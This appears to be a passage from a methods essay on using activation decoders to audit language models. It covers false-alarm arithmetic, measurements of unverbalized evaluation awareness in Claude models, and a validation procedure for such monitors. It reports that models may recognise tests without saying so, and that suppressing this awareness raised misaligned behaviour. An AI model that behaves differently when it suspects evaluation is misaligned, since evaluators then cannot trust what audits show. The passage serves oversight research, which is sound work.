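Testing more hypotheses raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing more tokens does. Twenty hypotheses at 50 tokens make 1,000 tests, and if each has a 1% false alarm rate and the tests are independent, at least one false alarm is nearly certain. An auditor who reports only the highest score leaves out the other 999 results. To give the same guarantee as a single likelihood ratio of 100, the highest of 1,000 ratios has to reach 100,000, which is 6.9 nats higher on the log scale. Every paraphrase, layer and question the auditor tries adds to the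 number of tests.

Averaging the ratios across tokens can be less wasteful, but it requires calibrated ratios, which average 1 over cases where the hypothesis is false. The average of 50 such ratios also has an expected value of 1, however strongly the tokens depend on one another. Therefore, at most 1% of transcripts for which the hypothesis is false can have an average ratio of 100 or more. If one token has a ratio of 500 and the other 49 have ratios of 0.5, the average is about 10.5, so the one high-ratio token counts for much less than it would alone. A simpler method is to choose the best hypothesis using half of the transcripts and test only that one on the other half.

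### Measuring evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this kind of rule to measure unverbalized evaluation awareness, where a model represents a situation as a test without writing that it is one. They took Opus 4.6 transcripts from seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. From each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens in the model's responses and generated an NLA description for each token. They counted a transcript as aware if a language model judged that at least one description showed awareness of a test. This measure uses generated text rather than decoder scores, but it has the same problems with thresholds and scale.

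The rule flagged two of 50 control transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. This 4% rate was used as an approximate noise floor. Measured awareness was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own text.

Two flags in 50 control transcripts give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14% for the true flag rate, so an evaluation with a rate slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary work. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions, but that figure alone can't establish how often ordinary transcripts are flagged. If the remaining 3% were false alarms that occurred independently at every token, the any-of-50 rule would flag 78% of ordinary transcripts. The control shows that the real rate is far lower.

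The manipulations described earlier are stronger evidence. When the researchers steered the model towards the idea of a test, measured awareness rose on all six evaluations, and it fell on all six when they steered the model away from it. With more realistic prompts, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise. In one such prompt, an exam question about a chemical compound was rewritten as a message from someone who had just made it in the lab.

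They conclude that the measure is "best read as a relative metric" for comparing evaluations or conditions, and call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary. On the blackmail test, even tokens next to the model's written suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it. The results therefore support statements such as "these edits made the evaluation look less like a test to Opus 4.6", as long as the NLA, the judge and the sampling rule stay the same.

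A change of unit can alter the result as much as a change of model. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied a verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns in simulated audits. It found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns, mostly unverbalized, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. But 28.7% of conversation branches contained some unverbalized awareness, as did a majority of complete investigations. (Some investigations ended with a debrief that discussed evaluation openly, which may have raised the last figure.)

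This study used a larger control of about 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions, only seven of which (0.3%) showed latent awareness. Anthropic cautions that the rate of spurious readings could be higher in high-stakes settings, which many of the audits imitate. Coding sessions differ greatly from conversations that involve shutting the model down or a user in distress. The verbalizer's results correlated only weakly with those of a linear probe for evaluation awareness, so Anthropic chose examples that both methods had flagged. Neither study reports a miss rate, because nobody knows in which transcripts the model actually suspected a test.

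Comparing model versions is even harder. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses results from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge scored each for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. The share scoring at least 6 was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

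An NLA is built from copies of its target model, so comparing model generations can also mean comparing decoders. If a method detects a share $t$ of the true cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the true share $x$ follows from the observed share $o$:

$$x = \frac{o - f}{t - f}$$

Suppose, with invented error rates, that the method detects 80% of the true cases for the model that scored 43% and 65% for the model that scored 36%, with 5% false alarms for both. The true shares are then 51% and 52%, so the apparent increase comes entirely from the better detection rate. An auditor can't make this correction without measuring the detection rate $t$ and the false-alarm rate $f$ for each model.

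The 43% leaves out transcripts with weaker signs that the model noticed a test, because a score of 6 or higher requires the readings to connect that awareness to a concrete choice. The scale therefore includes a claim about causes, for which readings alone are weak evidence. cheema argues that the card offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Anthropic tested this more directly in an early version of Mythos Preview by suppressing representations related to evaluation awareness. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, with the largest effect on cooperation with misuse.

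Anthropic has used activation readers in several assessments this year. It tried activation oracles as practical tools when assessing Opus 4.6 in February, and its June card for Claude Mythos 5 has a section on automated monitoring of activations. Even so, its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes. Outside evaluators may not be able to check activation-based measurements. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, based its assessment of Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research on API access and some information from Anthropic. An API normally returns text, so API access alone would not be enough to compute a decoder score.

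### When no listed hypothesis is true

Forced choice divides 100% among the candidates even when all of them are false. One possible remedy is to add "None of these." to the list. Suppose the oracle in the recurring example gives this sentence a score of -12.0. Its share after rescaling is under 0.1%, but only because the phrase is rare as an answer, so the low share isn't evidence that the list is complete. The phrase also has no clear meaning unless the oracle is given the list, and then it can guess from the list.

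PMI offers a better way to leave room for an unlisted hypothesis. If at most one candidate can be true and the PMIs measure support exactly, each candidate's posterior is its prior times $e^{\mathrm{PMI}}$, and nothing forces the total to be 100%. The rest is the probability that no candidate is true:

$$P(\text{none} \mid h) = 1 - \sum_i p(H_i)\,e^{\mathrm{PMI}_i}$$

Suppose an auditor lists twenty secret words and gives each a prior of 2.5%, leaving a 50% chance that the real word is not on the list. One word has a PMI of +3.0 and each of the others has a PMI of -1.0. The first word then gets a probability of 50%, the other nineteen share 17%, and unlisted words get 32%. Rescaling the listed words' probabilities to sum to 100% would have given the first word 74%. The auditor has to guess how likely the list is to contain the real word, and errors in the PMIs can push the total above 100%,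 though that would at least expose the errors.

Another option is a minimum PMI, below which the auditor reports no finding. If the baseline is right, at most a share $e^{-k}$ of activations can give a sentence a PMI of $k$ or more. With twenty candidates, a minimum of 7.6 nats would keep the chance of any false finding below 1%. But the PMI of "This is a test." can't exceed 7.0, so the sentence would fail even if the decoder were certain of it. A better option is to set a separate threshold for each sentence, using real activations that lack the property it describes. To keep the same 1% overall limit, only 1 in 2,000 of those activations may exceed each threshold, so every sentence needs several thousand of them.

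The candidates' total probability before rescaling is a less reliable warning that the right answer is missing, because the total can be low even when the list includes it. Torrielli and colleagues found that forced choice often identified a secret word that the oracle hardly ever wrote. In the recurring example the total is below 1%, and the right answer could still be on the list.

### A validation procedure

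Before relying on a decoder score for a claim such as "The model suspects a test", an auditor could take these steps:

1. Write down the claim, its rivals, the question, the layer, the tokens and the rule for flagging before looking at the transcripts under audit.
2. Collect matched controls in which the text around the scored token is the same but the property differs. Run the oracle without activations as well, and give the text to an ordinary language model. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, which includes the tests on censored topics and incomplete problems described earlier, recommends that a run without activations and tasks that text inversion can't solve become standard checks. In one of its tasks, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem and gave the same handful of numbers whatever the problem was.
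3. Write the same number of paraphrases for the claim and for each rival, and add up their probabilities. If the ranking depends on which paraphrases the auditor includes, it isn't usable.
4. Compute the baselines from real activations in the population the auditor will monitor, with the same question and layer.
5. Fit any recalibration on some hypotheses and test it on others. Leave the true hypothesis off some of the lists, to see whether the confidence falls.
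6. Apply the complete rule to new transcripts, and count false alarms per transcript. Estimate the miss rate from models with a planted property.
7. Repeat the measurements whenever the target model, the decoder or the question changes. A fixed set of control transcripts makes this easier. If their scores shift, the old threshold no longer has its measured error rates.

The evidence for these steps comes mostly from single words, generated text and ordinary language models. For whole sentences scored by an activation oracle, most of the procedure is an inference:

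| Step | Closest test | Status for whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the rule in advance | None; it follows from the arithmetic of multiple testing. | Inferred |
| Matched controls | They exposed false successes in oracles' written answers, and Denamganaï used mismatched evidence as a floor for judges of NLA descriptions. | Tested on generated text, inferred for scores |
| Several paraphrases | They changed the results of multiple-choice tests, and paraphrasing removed the reconstructor's advantage for true accounts. | Inferred |
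| Baselines from real activations | Averages over real inputs improved text classification. | Inferred |
| Held-out hypotheses | Torrielli and colleagues tried one split of twenty words, and calibration transferred well on some oracles and badly on others. | Tested for single words only |
| Lists without the truth | None. | Untested |
| Error rates per transcript | Two NLA studies measured how often ordinary coding work triggered a flag, but not how often they missed real awareness. | Partly tested on generated text |
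| Recalibration after a change of model | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions but did not study this carefully. | Inferred |
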